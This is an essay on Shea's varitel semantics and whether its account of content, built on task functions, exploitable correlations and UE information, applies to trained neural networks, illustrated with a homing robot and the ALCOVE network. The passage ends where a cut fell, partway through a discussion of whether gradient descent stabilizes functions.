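# Task functions and exploited relations: Shea's varitel semantics applied to neural networks

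## What gives an internal state its content, and why history was thought to matter

Varitel semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what makes an internal state of a system, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, represent one thing rather than another. The philosopher Nicholas Shea set it out in a 2018 book. It descends from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain representation through biological function, but it accepts more sources of function than most of them do. Shea intends it for the low-level states that cognitive science studies, and sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious experience. Some philosophers now ask whether theories of this kind also apply to artificial neural networks.

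When a woman reaches for a cup, some cells in her visual system change their firing with the cup's position, which guides her hand to the right place. A neuroscientist will say that the firing represents where the cup is. The firing is the *vehicle*, a physical state with electrical and chemical properties and effects on other cells. The position of the cup is its *content*, what the vehicle is about. The content determines when the vehicle is correct. The firing is correct if the cup is where the firing represents it to be, and incorrect if it is somewhere else, as when a mirror has misled her. In an artificial network, the vehicle would be a pattern of activation, the set of numbers that the network's units take on as it processes an input.

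The content question is what gives a vehicle its particular content, or any content at all. The word "cup" is about cups because English speakers understand it that way, but understanding a word is itself a mental state with content. As Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics*, a theory that explains mental states by further mental states that interpret them starts a regress. Some states must therefore have content without an interpreter. Teleosemantic theories also aim to explain content in terms a natural scientist could accept, so their explanations cannot rely on meaning or intention.

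### Correlation and error

The obvious candidate is correlation. The cells fire in a certain way when the cup is on the left, so on this view that pattern of firing represents that the cup is on the left. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", treats this as the least restrictive notion in use, under which an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on. By that standard, a hidden layer of a network represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents her level of excitement. Machine-learning researchers do a good deal of useful work with this notion.

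Equating a state's content with the information it carries leaves no room for mistakes. Baker and colleagues compare two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes, so that she reaches left for things on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the scene as the other person's do, so a measure of information can't detect her error. Correlation also fails to pick out a single content. Certain cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and their firing correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a small element of texture.

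Moving from correlation to causation does not help much. If a state represents whatever causes it, it can never misrepresent, because the cause of any apparent error becomes part of its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, in whom a small fox one day triggers the belief that cats usually trigger. On this theory, the belief is about cats or small foxes, so Joan is right. Jerry Fodor, who pressed the point in the 1980s, called it the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

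A theory of content has to address this, because much of the reason for talking about content is to explain failure. For example, someone reaching for a cup may close her hand on air because her visual system had the cup in the wrong place. Fred Dretske went further, in a passage quoted in Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, and held that a system's ability to get things right amounts to something like meaning only if the system can also get them wrong.

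Trained networks raise the same difficulty. Researchers have found that the activations of large models become more alike as the models improve, even across different designs and kinds of data, and some have suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that the measurements compare only which inputs produce similar activations in each model. Even a perfect match would not settle what any activation in either model is about, or when it would be mistaken. They also cite follow-up work by Gröger and colleagues, in which many of the resemblances disappeared after a correction for chance correlations, which become more common as models grow.

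### Functions with a history

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, and a heart that stops pumping has failed at something. Etiological theories explain functions by their history. Karen Neander's 1991 definition says that an organ's function is whatever organs of its type did for the fitness of the organism's ancestors that led natural selection to favour the genotype behind it. An earlier text by Papineau, *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, gives a more general account, on which the purpose of A is to do B if and only if A is there now because some past process selected things that do B. That process can be learning as well as evolution, so a pigeon that has learnt to press a bar for food presses it, in this sense, in order to get food. A function can also go unfulfilled most of the time. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg,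 even though nearly all sperm die without doing so.

Function therefore supplies a standard that correlation lacked, one that a state can fail to meet and that nobody has to set. On a *purely etiological account*, content depends only on functions fixed by past selection or some similar history. The main theories in this tradition disagree about which function matters.

Dretske began with what states indicate. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition if, given suitable background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. Indication in this sense is never false, but a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so. Conditioning is one way to acquire such a function. As Stich summarises the account, an inner state comes to cause a movement because it indicates some condition, and indicating that condition then becomes its function.

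Ruth Millikan looks instead to the parts of a system that use a state, which she calls its consumers. A state's content is the condition that had to hold, on the past occasions that explain why such consumers survived, for them to do their job by relying on it. Papineau gives a similar view as a formula. A consumer responds to state R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to achieve end E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. Vervet monkeys look up at one of their alarm calls, and looking up is the right thing to do if an eagle is coming, so the call represents an eagle, even if clouds and aeroplanes set it off more often than eagles do. (In his earlier work Papineau started from desires: a desire is for the result that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief is true if acting on it would satisfy the desires it works with.)

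Neander returns to a causal account, but limits it to perception. She holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the system was selected to respond to by producing that state. Since a visual system responds to objects by responding to light, she adds a clause to keep the content *distal* (in the environment) rather than *proximal* (at the system's inputs). The system was selected to respond to light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so the content is the object.

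A honeybee that has found food may perform a waggle dance on the comb, waggling as she runs in a straight line. The length of the run varies with the distance of the food, and its direction with the food's direction. *How Animals Communicate* adds that the dance also reflects how desirable the find is, and that returning foragers often do not dance when food is plentiful. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-second run straight up the comb sends other bees one kilometre towards the sun. The dancer is the producer, and the bees that follow her are the consumers, whose flights have the function of getting food. The content of the dance depends on why such flights, made after dances like this one, helped ancestral colonies to survive. They helped because there was nectar one kilometre towards the sun. Oxygen and gravity also had to be there, but they did not vary with the dance, so on a common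 reading of Millikan they are not part of its content. By the same rule, a longer run at another angle goes with another place.

If a farmer mows the flowers while the forager is dancing, the other bees fly out and find nothing. The dance still means that there is nectar at that spot, because past successes fixed its content, so the dance is false.

### Where these accounts run into trouble

Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, notes that teleosemantic theories explain error better than their rivals, but are controversial because they let an organism's history affect the content of its present thoughts. The standard illustration is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. On these theories, Swampman's internal states would have no functions, and so no content, because it has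 no history. Likewise, the dances of bees in a duplicate hive would have no content, even though the bees would still dance, fly out and find nectar.

States can also be too new for selection to have favoured them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, a desire from which no ancestor of his ever benefited. One reply is that he has built the desire out of older concepts that do have histories. Another comes from Millikan (1989), who argues that an item can derive a function from the device that made it, if that device normally performs the function by making items of that sort. This works best where the device has a narrow function, such as recognising faces. A general ability to find patterns in sound has no such function to pass on, so someone who uses it to learn a bird's song might be tracking the species,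 one particular bird, or only the sound.

Appealing to selection also raises the question of how definite contents are. Selection favours whole chains of effects, and theorists can base content on different links in the chain. The usual example is a frog that snaps at flies. Pietroski invented another in 1992, about colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that red things produce and that they enjoy, so they climb a hill each morning to see something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Given this same evolutionary history, the inner state represents the absence of snorf on Millikan's theory and the presence of red on Neander's.

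The last complaint is that content merely labels behaviour. We could predict every flight from a complete causal description of the hive, running from the sugar in the forager's crop, through her movements and the nerves of the bees around her, to the muscles that carry them off. That description would not mention what a dance is about, so it is fair to ask what content adds. Tyler Burge similarly objects that teleosemantic theories attribute representations even to plants and bacteria, where he argues that talk of representation explains nothing.

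### How training shapes a network

Large language models have no biological ancestors, though they do have a history of another kind. Landau and Keren observe that a theory that bases content on evolution alone will be hard to apply to these models.

A neural network is a calculation carried out by layers of simple units. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or a list of numbers that stands for a piece of text. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which the next layer takes as input, and the last layer gives the output. In a network that classifies images, early layers may come to detect edges and later ones the parts of objects. The weights determine what each layer detects,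 and they are learned in training rather than written by a programmer.

Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes an example, a formula measures the *error*, or how far the output is from the target, and *gradient descent* changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For example, a network with a single weight *w* might output *w* times its input. If the input is 2, the target is 6 and *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* lowers the error. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from *w*. This changes the weight to 1.8, the output to 3.6 and the error to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* close to 3, where the error is zero. Training a large model follows the same procedure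 but adjusts billions of weights at once.

Language models typically learn in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network is given existing text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. In *preference training*, people or other models evaluate the network's outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers, and training then adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of output more probable.

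After training, the weights have their present values because of how earlier changes affected the error or the score. This is close to Papineau's definition of a purpose. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that training is a form of artificial selection, and that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimising the error. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also draws on teleosemantics to argue that AI systems have contents.

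The parallel is loose in places, since evolution keeps the more successful of several competing variants, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change would improve a single network. Someone who takes "selection" strictly could deny that training selects anything. But conditioning also reshapes a single animal, and Dretske and Papineau both count it as a source of functions, so this objection looks weaker against their theories than against one that requires competing variants. It also matters little that training acts on weights while the vehicles are activations, which can be gone a moment later. Natural selection likewise acted on how bees dance and follow dances, even though each dance is new.

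It is harder to say what the functions would be. Pretraining scores only how well predicted tokens match actual ones, so its history most plainly supports the function of predicting text. An activation might help with prediction because it correlates with a city's location, but a record of falling error does not settle whether the activation is about the city or only about the words that tend to follow its name. In preference training, the judges may care whether an answer is true, but still only their verdicts affect the weights.

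## A robot that returns to its charger: robustness and stabilization

Before we can say what functions a trained network has, we need to know what it takes for any system to have a task. Shea works this out partly through an imaginary robot that moves back and forth along a line with a power source at a point T. Wherever the robot starts, it travels to T and stops there. If someone blocks it or pushes it off course, it heads for T again as soon as it is free.

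Four internal quantities produce this behaviour. The first, *r*, varies with the robot's position on the line. The second, *t*, has a fixed value that matches the position of the power source. The third, δ = *t* − *r*, varies with the distance still to go, and it sets the fourth, *a*, which drives the wheels. Shea gives no numbers, but suppose that T is at 10 and the robot moves by half of δ at each step. If it starts at 2, δ is 8, so it moves 4 units to 6. There δ is 4, so it moves to 8, and then to 9, 9.5 and 9.75. If it starts at 16, δ is −6. Because δ is negative, the robot moves the other way, through 13, 11.5 and 10.75, approaching 10 from above.

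Now suppose a fault makes *r* read 3 too high. At position 2, *r* is 5, so δ is only 5 and the robot moves to 4.5. It keeps going until it is very close to 7, where *r* reads 10, δ is zero and the wheels stop. A natural explanation of why it has not recharged is that *r* represented it as being at 10 when it was at 7. Shea wants a theory of content to make sense of explanations like this one, in which correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. (Which correlations count as the contents of *r* and δ depends on a further notion, UE information.)

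But the faulty robot is as consistent as the working one. It goes to 7 whether it starts at 2, 16 or anywhere else. We can call this a failure only if we have some reason to say that its task was to reach 10, and its present behaviour does not give us one.

### Robust outcomes

Shea builds tasks out of two ingredients, robustness and stabilization. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, quotes his definitions in full. The first says that an output F of a system S is a *robust outcome function* of S if and only if two things are true:

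- various different inputs can each lead S to produce F, and
- S produces F under varied external circumstances, of the sort that could affect whether it succeeds.

"Output" covers movements, actions and their consequences, so reaching the charger can be an output as much as turning the wheels.

Shea's model for this is human reaching. If an experimenter shifts a target while a person's eyes are jumping towards it, the person does not notice, but their hand corrects its path and lands on the target. A slower mechanism keeps this correction mechanism calibrated. People wearing prism goggles that displace the scene by 15 degrees miss by nearly that much at first but hit the target again after a series of attempts. Patients with damage to the cerebellum still correct a reach in progress, but they do not adapt to the goggles.

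A ball that shook constantly would fail the definition of robustness, even though it would reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points. It would shake in the same way whatever happened to it, so its behaviour would not be a response to any input. The definition does not require a system to have several ways of reaching the outcome. A plant that scatters its seeds in every direction has only one way of getting a seed into a patch of light, but it can still qualify if several cues about the season affect when it scatters them.

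It is less clear what makes two inputs different. Shea says that if a detector goes into the same state at 19.5, 20 and 20.5 degrees, those temperatures count as one input, whereas a temperature and an increase in light would count as two. Otherwise he leaves it to the facts of each case. Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, objects that this leaves two readings, neither of which suits Shea. On the weak reading, anything that natural selection has shaped is robust, so the condition excludes nothing. On the strong reading, a system needs two separate channels of information about the same distant fact. One of Shea's own examples suggests this reading: a flower's closing in the evening is a task of the plant if both light and temperature affect it, but not if only temperature does.

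The strong reading would exclude the robot, which has a single sensor for its position, and Shea plainly means to include it. An intermediate reading, which requires a system to reach the same outcome by behaving differently in different conditions, would fit the robot better. The temperature detector does the same thing at 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, but the robot moves differently from 2 than from 16, and both movements take it to the same place. Shea does not state this criterion. In correspondence that Sánchez reports, he says that robustness comes in degrees and has no sharp boundary. Sánchez replies that a theory needs a boundary if we are to use it to tell where talk of representation helps. That seems too strict, since the help could also come in degrees. In any case, many trained networks are far from the boundary. A good image classifier, for example, gives the label "cat" to photographs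 that share almost no pixel values.

### Why the past comes in

Robustness does not distinguish the sound robot from the faulty one. Shea makes the same point about a guided missile that misrepresents its own location and so reliably lands one kilometre north of its target. Egan holds that robust correlations between a system's inner states and the world can explain its behaviour without reference to content. Shea replies to her in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that such correlations may explain how a system keeps producing an outcome, but not why that outcome, rather than another, counts as a success. A success in his sense need not be good. In a reply to different reviewers, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2021) gives the examples of catching a child who falls off a climbing frame and stabbing someone in the heart, either of which can be a success.

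Shea singles out outcomes whose production in the past helps to explain why the system produces them now. Larry Wright proposed a similar idea in 1973. On his formula, a thing S has the function of doing F if F is a consequence of S's being there, and S is there because it does F. This fits hearts and learned habits, but it also fits things we wouldn't normally say have functions. For example, a small rock on a river bed holds a larger rock in place, and the larger rock keeps the small one from washing away. Similarly, a hose that leaks poisonous gas keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to repair it.

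Neither the rock nor the hose responds to inputs, so the demand for robustness would already prevent them from having tasks. Shea narrows the formula anyway. He thinks that any single condition broad enough to cover all the cases he wants will let in others that he does not want, and he replaces it with a list. An output F is a *stabilized function* of S if and only if producing F has been systematically stabilized in at least one of three ways:

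1. by contributing directly to the evolutionary success of systems of S's kind that produce F,
2. by contributing, through learning, to S's disposition to produce F, or
3. if S is an organism, by contributing directly to its persistence.

"Directly" picks out one or a few effects in a chain. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving the arm and getting the grape both help reinforce the behaviour, but only getting the grape does so directly. "Systematically" rules out effects that contribute only by chance.

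Shea objects to a forward-looking account, which would count any outcome that would help the system survive or earn it a reward, because almost any outcome would help in some circumstances. An outcome's likely future benefits also cannot cause a system to produce it, but its past benefits can have shaped the system that now produces it.

Finally, F is a *task function* of S if and only if it is a robust outcome function of S and either it is a stabilized function of S or someone intentionally designed S to produce it.

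### Four sources of function

Evolution is the most familiar source of stabilization. Shea includes selection that has not yet spread a trait through the whole population, and selection among practices that people pass on culturally. Ordinary training adjusts a single network, so it doesn't give the network a history of such selection. Engineers sometimes breed networks by mutation and selection, and the first clause might apply to those networks.

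Learning with feedback can give a behaviour a function within one lifetime, whatever the learning mechanism evolved to do. If a child claps, sees a parent smile, and claps more as a result, the clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile. In a laboratory, people learn to press a different key for each of two pictures because correct presses earn points that they can exchange for money. It does not matter why money reinforces their behaviour, only that it does. One version of Shea's robot also learns. Its *t* takes a new random value from time to time, so the robot might go to 4 on one occasion and to 13 on another. When it happens to reach 10, recharging fixes *t* at its current value. From then on, reaching 10 is a stabilized function of the robot, so the robot fails if a fault in *r* later sends it to 7.

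This is the source that most plainly applies to neural networks. Shea describes training a network as tuning by feedback about performance, though exactly how his definition applies to gradient descent has to be worked out from its wording. He intends the second clause to cover learning from outcomes close to F and from the bad consequences of missing it, as when a rat in a tank of water learns the way to a hidden platform partly because swimming is unpleasant. This matters for networks because an untrained network seldom produces the right output, so there is little past success to reinforce. The one-weight network described earlier, with outputs of 2 and then 3.6 for a target of 6, improved without ever having been right.

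A network's functions can belong to the network rather than to its engineers, even though people choose the error measure it learns from, because the second clause can be met no matter who arranged the feedback. What a macaque learns is likewise its own, even when experimenters decide when it gets its juice.

Stabilization by persistence applies only to organisms. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. This takes it somewhere safer often enough that its past tumbles partly explain why it is still alive. *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea* (2020), a review of the book, mentions earthworms, whose burrowing improves the soil for earthworms. Shea relies on the biological category of organism without defining it, but he has in mind systems that continually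 rebuild themselves, so a car that repairs some of its own faults would not count.

A chatbot that a company keeps running because customers like its answers persists, in a sense, because of what it does. But the third clause covers only organisms, so it doesn't apply to the chatbot or, strictly, to the robot. Shea says that reaching T becomes a task function if the robot would stop moving for good without recharging, but that is not enough by his own definition. The version of the robot that learns is a safer example.

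Design differs from the other three because it requires no history of success. An engineer could build a robot that finds a power source by many routes and uses the energy to blow itself up. That outcome would be a task function even though no feedback would ever stabilize it. But the function depends on what the engineer intended, and an intention already has content. Design therefore gives a system only derived content and cannot help explain how content arises in the first place. Shea includes design because designed systems otherwise resemble the rest, then largely sets it aside. He also distinguishes it from the more direct case of a database entry, which represents whatever the programmer intends it to represent, even if the database performs no task.

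Networks can have task functions by design. If engineers build a network to detect tumours, and it does so robustly, then detecting tumours is its task function on Shea's definition. To find out whether the network has contents of its own, we have to look at learning.

### Why the ingredients belong together

Shea justifies combining robustness with a list of historical processes in one definition by arguing that they belong to a natural cluster, which he finds throughout the animal world. Its three members are outcomes that a system produces robustly, a past process that stabilized those outcomes, and an internal mechanism whose states bear usable relations to the surroundings. They occur together more often than chance would predict, for two reasons. First, stabilizing processes tend to make outcomes robust. Learning, for instance, gives an animal new routes to food and a better sense of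 when to take them. Second, one good way to achieve an outcome robustly is to keep track of the relevant facts and compute with them.

Shea's example is a mountain chickadee, a small bird that hides food and comes back for it. She can find the food from different starting points and however she has hidden it. Food she found earlier has kept her alive and reinforced the habit, and the same habit helped her ancestors reproduce, so all three kinds of stabilization support the same function. If we know that a system belongs to the cluster, we can infer a good deal more about it, such as that it can probably combine evidence from different senses.

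The properties in the cluster still do not always occur together. In many animals, natural selection has produced several backup mechanisms to ensure that the traits of one sex develop together. The outcome is robust and stabilized, but no representation is involved. In the 2021 reply, Shea discusses frogs that can still wipe an irritant off various parts of the body, and with different limbs, after experimenters have destroyed their brains. If they do this through a collection of direct reflexes, he says, then they have achieved robustness without representations, and only an investigation of the mechanism can determine whether this is so. The same should hold for networks. A network that had merely memorised the right answers might behave like one that computed them over a wide range of inputs, and a record of successful training would not distinguish the two.

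Sánchez doubts that robustness and stabilization complement each other. We can establish that a system is robust by examining how it works now, so if robustness is what makes talk of representation worthwhile, the system's history seems unnecessary. Shea replies that the two are separate ideas connected by natural processes. A more direct answer is that examining the faulty robot's circuits would show that it homes in on 7, but not that 7 is the wrong place.

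Shea argues from the usefulness of content in explanations to its reality. In their review of the book, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Calder and Lee want a defence of that kind of inference, and they remain unconvinced that the theory delivers the realism he wants. Shea says that scientists discover representations rather than posit them. The cluster exists whether or not anyone finds it useful, but that leaves open whether "representation" is the right name for what scientists have found in it.

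### One framework, several theories

"Task function" is a convenient label for four different conditions, and Shea does not claim that anything deeper unites them. He also recognises two kinds of usable relation between inner states and the world, correlation and structural correspondence. Any of the four conditions can combine with either relation, which gives eight combinations, each sufficient for content but none necessary. Shea does not argue that content must be plural in this way, but he declines to look for a single condition that covers every case because he expects that it would also cover too much. A network that met none of the eight would therefore lack the kinds of content Shea has described, but it might still have content of another kind.

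Shea's account is also limited to states he calls *subpersonal*, meaning that their content doesn't depend on consciousness, the justification of a person's beliefs, giving reasons to other people, or sentence-like structure. In his 2021 reply, he says he has no argument that beliefs and conscious states get their contents differently, but the simpler cases were hard enough and he is unsure whether the account extends to the others. The theory might therefore specify what a pattern of activation in a chatbot represents, but it would leave open whether the chatbot believes anything.

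Because the sources are independent, they can also conflict. Rats will learn to press a lever that sends an electric current straight into the reward centres of the brain. Pressing the lever doesn't help the rat survive or reproduce, and may make both less likely. But it is a stabilized function under the learning clause, and if the rat can do it from various positions, it is a task function too. A state that guides the rat to the lever can then represent where the lever is, and a rat that presses the wrong spot because of an error in that state has failed. Shea counts this as real content, though he thinks content-based explanations are less valuable in such marginal cases than in the chickadee's. He adds that content would probably not be an important category if all the cases in nature were marginal.

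Conversely, a function supplied by evolution can end an animal's life. Some male spiders approach a mate that will eat them, and the states that guide the approach get their content from such a function. Other states in the same spider regulate its body and get their contents from having kept it alive. One system can have several functions that don't serve a common good, and content is always relative to one or more of them.

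### Whether staying alive sets a standard

Persistence is the stabilizing process most open to challenge. *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions* (Hartog, 2026) argues that it cannot play the role Shea gives it. Success and failure require a standard, and a stabilizing process creates one only if it favours some outcomes over others because of their consequences. Natural selection and learning with feedback both do this, but an organism's continued survival seems not to.

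Shea concedes that when a behaviour helps keep an organism alive, it raises the chance of everything the organism does, not just that behaviour. If a bacterium tumbles away from a toxin and also leaks a harmless chemical to no purpose, its survival preserves both the tumbling and the leaking.

He replies that persistence works indirectly, because an animal that stays alive has more time to learn, and learning can make the behaviour more robust. This is true, but it does not justify the third clause. If the animal learns from the results of the behaviour, the second clause already gives the behaviour a function, and the reply does not apply to an organism that cannot learn, such as the bacterium.

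A better defence relies on the word "contributing". Survival preserves both the tumbling and the leaking, but only the tumbling helped the bacterium survive, so its history does distinguish between them. But the rock in the river has the same sort of history. Suppose it holds the larger rock in place and also shelters some weed. Only holding the larger rock has kept it where it is, yet Shea does not think that rocks have functions. His list excludes the rock because it is not an organism, but being an organism is not a way of favouring one outcome over another. He could reply that organisms belong to the natural cluster and rocks do not. But selection or learning nearly always operates as well in the organisms that make up the cluster, so they are poor evidence that persistence alone could set a standard.

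A different version of the idea would meet Hartog's demand. The philosopher Justin Garson has argued that functions can arise when some things last longer than others, even if none reproduce. If half the bacteria in a population tumble and half do not, the tumblers will come to outnumber the rest, and this does favour tumbling. But this is a fact about the population, whereas Shea's clause concerns the past of a single organism.

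Hartog's objection therefore seems to succeed against persistence on its own, and Shea could drop the clause with little loss. The chickadee would keep its functions through selection and learning, and the bacterium through selection. Only organisms with neither would lose their functions, such as one assembled by chance and unable to learn. Trained networks would be unaffected, because they were never eligible under that clause. Gradient descent also meets the demand that persistence fails to meet, since each step moves a network towards outputs with less error and away from the alternatives.

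## A small network that sorts objects: content from correlations

A task function specifies what a system can succeed or fail at, but not what any of its internal states is about. To identify what they are about, Shea looks at how the system performs the task. His simplest example from machine learning is ALCOVE, a network that the psychologist John Kruschke published in 1992.

ALCOVE has three layers. The input nodes respond to features of an object, such as its size and brightness. Each node in the middle, or *hidden*, layer responds most strongly to one object, an *exemplar*, and so works a bit like a name for it. The last layer has a node for each category. Training adjusts how much each feature counts and how strongly each exemplar node drives each category node. Shea supposes that the network has learned to put objects of category A into box A and objects of category B into box B. It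 does this for many different objects, and feedback on its past sorting explains why it sorts this way now, so putting objects of category A into box A is one of its task functions.

An object arrives, the node for exemplar 1 (node 1) becomes active, and the object ends up in box A. The activity of node 1 is the vehicle. Its content could be the object, the object's features, its category or the box it will go into.

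### Correlations a system can use

Shea starts from probability. An item *a* in state F carries *correlational information* about whether *b* is in state G if and only if

P(G*b* | F*a*) ≠ P(G*b*),

that is, if the probability that *b* is in G changes once we take into account that *a* is in F. Suppose the network meets ten objects equally often, five from each category. The probability that the next object is exemplar 1 is 0.1. If it rises to 0.8 when node 1 is active, then the node's activity carries information about exemplar 1.

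Some correlations extend to new cases only by accident. Shea imagines a shade of green that, on meat, is a sign of a harmful bacterium. Someone who falls ill after eating green meat might then avoid leaves of the same shade. If those leaves contain a plant toxin, she is right to avoid them, but only by luck, since the meat is harmful because of bacteria and the leaves because of the plant's defences. A correlation between F and G is *exploitable*, in Shea's sense, if there is some region throughout which F raises the probability of G for a single reason, or lowers it for a single reason. The region can be a place, a period or a set of things, and can be as small as one person's adolescence. The single underlying reason lets a system go beyond the cases that shaped it. Someone who has learned to date trees by their rings will be right about a tree with 42 rings even if she has never seen one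 with that number, because rings match years for the same reason in every tree.

This criterion still admits far too many correlations. In the robot that returns to its charger, *r* correlates with the robot's position on the line, but also with the activity of a sensor and, if a lamp stands at one end of the workbench, with the brightness of the light. Shea therefore asks which correlations explain the robot's success. The *UE information* (unmediated explanatory information) that a set of components carries is the exploitable correlational information that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions through an algorithm that the components implement. This means explaining how past processes stabilized the outcome, how the system produces it robustly, or both. Shea holds that a component represents any condition about which it carries UE information.

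A correlation plays a *mediated* role if it is relevant to the explanation only given a further correlation. If we use the correlation between *r* and the light to explain why the robot reaches its charger, we have to add that the light fades steadily along the bench. The correlation between *r* and position needs no such addition. By this reasoning *r* represents the robot's position, *t* the charger's location, δ the distance still to go, and *a* the robot's speed. These contents also make sense of the steps between them, since subtracting a position from a target gives a distance. So the faulty robot's *r* does misrepresent where it is.

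### Six candidates for one node

Shea lists six things that the activity of an exemplar node makes more probable. For node 1 they are:

1. that the input nodes are active in a certain pattern,
2. that the object has the visual features characteristic of exemplar 1,
3. that the object is exemplar 1,
4. that the object has the visual features characteristic of category A,
5. that the object belongs to category A, and
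6. that the object will go into box A.

He puts them in decreasing order of strength, with the last two equal. Strength has to mean how much the probability changes. In the example with ten objects, an active node 1 might make it 95% probable that the object is an A and only 80% probable that it is exemplar 1. But half of all objects are As and only one in ten is exemplar 1, so the active node raises the probability of exemplar 1 more.

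Strength does not decide the content, or the pattern at the input nodes would win and every content would be proximal. That pattern explains successful sorting only if we add that it goes with a certain object, and the features characteristic of category A explain it only if we add that things with those features tend to be As. Shea says less about the features characteristic of exemplar 1. He holds only that an algorithm whose middle step registers groups of features would explain the sorting less well. (If exemplar 1 is the only object with those features, the two contents never come apart in practice, which raises a general problem about how definite contents are.)

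This leaves the exemplar, the category and the box. Shea assigns the category and the box to the output layer, and "this is exemplar 1" to node 1. The network then identifies the object from its features and selects the box from the object's identity. If node 1 represented the category instead, the hidden and output layers would both represent the category, and the hidden layer would not contribute a separate step.

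Recognising exemplar 1 helps the network sort only because exemplar 1 is an A, so one might object that the exemplar's role is mediated too. But the network contains this link, in the learned connection from node 1 to the node for category A. The link is a step in the algorithm, whereas the explanation has to bring in the fading of the light along the bench from outside. Shea says that intermediate steps don't count against a correlation, but this reply works only if we already know what the steps are. We therefore cannot determine contents from a list of correlations without some view of the algorithm.

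On Shea's view, contents depend on which correlations figure in a causal explanation, not on which description he finds most illuminating. He takes causal explanation to be objective, and adds that if it is not, every science has the same problem. The structure of ALCOVE gives him some support. If an experimenter moved exemplar 1 into category B, changing the connections from node 1 could correct the network while barely affecting how it classifies the other objects. This would be puzzling if all five nodes for category A had the same content, but we should expect it if each represents a different object.

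Shea reaches this result without identifying a consumer, the part of a system whose function fixes content on Millikan's theory. He thinks this is an advantage because consumer-based theories cannot easily explain why each layer in a chain represents a different aspect of the problem, and because brains also contain loops and parallel routes in which no single part uses a given state. The same approach tends to give distal contents. For example, JIM, a later and deeper network, has a layer that detects simple three-dimensional shapes. On Shea's account, this layer represents the shapes of objects in the world rather than their effects on the network's inputs.

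### Strengthening and weakening a correlation

Shea's practical test for UE information is to find, for a given component, the correlation that would most increase the system's chance of performing its task if strengthened, and most reduce it if weakened. Suppose noise in the robot sometimes puts *r* in the wrong state. Tightening the match between *r* and position would help the robot reach its charger more than tightening the match between *r* and the light would, because light is an imperfect guide to position.

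The test provides only evidence, and it applies only to natural properties. Without that restriction, the best candidate for the content of *r* would be something like "the robot is at this position and there is no noise anywhere in the system", since a perfect correlation with that condition would nearly guarantee success.

In ALCOVE, the test clearly shows that the correlation with category matters most at the output layer and the correlation with features matters most at the input layer. Each input node responds to several objects from both categories, so making it track one exemplar or one category more closely would help the network sort some objects but hinder it with others.

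It is harder to determine what the hidden layer represents. Suppose that the node for the right object becomes active 80% of the time, the node for another object of the same category 15% of the time, and the node for an object of the other category 5% of the time. Suppose also that the output layer makes no mistakes of its own. Confusing two objects of the same category doesn't cause a sorting error, since both go into the same box, so the network sorts correctly 95% of the time. The table shows what happens if the hidden layer improves in different ways.

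| Change to the hidden layer | Right object | Wrong object, same category | Wrong object, other category | Correct sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 15% | 5% | 95% |
| All errors halve | 90% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Confusions within a category disappear | 95% | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Confusions across categories turn into confusions within one | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% |

Shea, who gives no figures, says that strengthening the correlation with exemplar or with category would improve performance to the same extent. That is true if all errors shrink in proportion, as in the second row, or if either correlation becomes perfect, since sorting then reaches 100%. But in the third row the correlation with exemplar is much stronger and performance does not improve, while in the last row only the correlation with category is stronger and performance improves by the full amount. So if anything,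 the test favours category, the content Shea rejects. He calls the result equivocal and relies instead on the argument that a sequence of features, exemplar and category describes how the network works, whereas one of features, category and category leaves out some of its structure. This is consistent, because he never offered the test as a definition, but it means that measuring performance alone could not tell us what node 1 represents.

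### Whether gradient descent stabilizes anything

All of this assumes that training gave ALCOVE a task function. Shea thinks it did, because training replaces arrangements of weights that tend to produce mistakes and stabilizes those that produce correct behaviour. Taken literally, this sounds like a choice among rival arrangements, but gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single set of weights.

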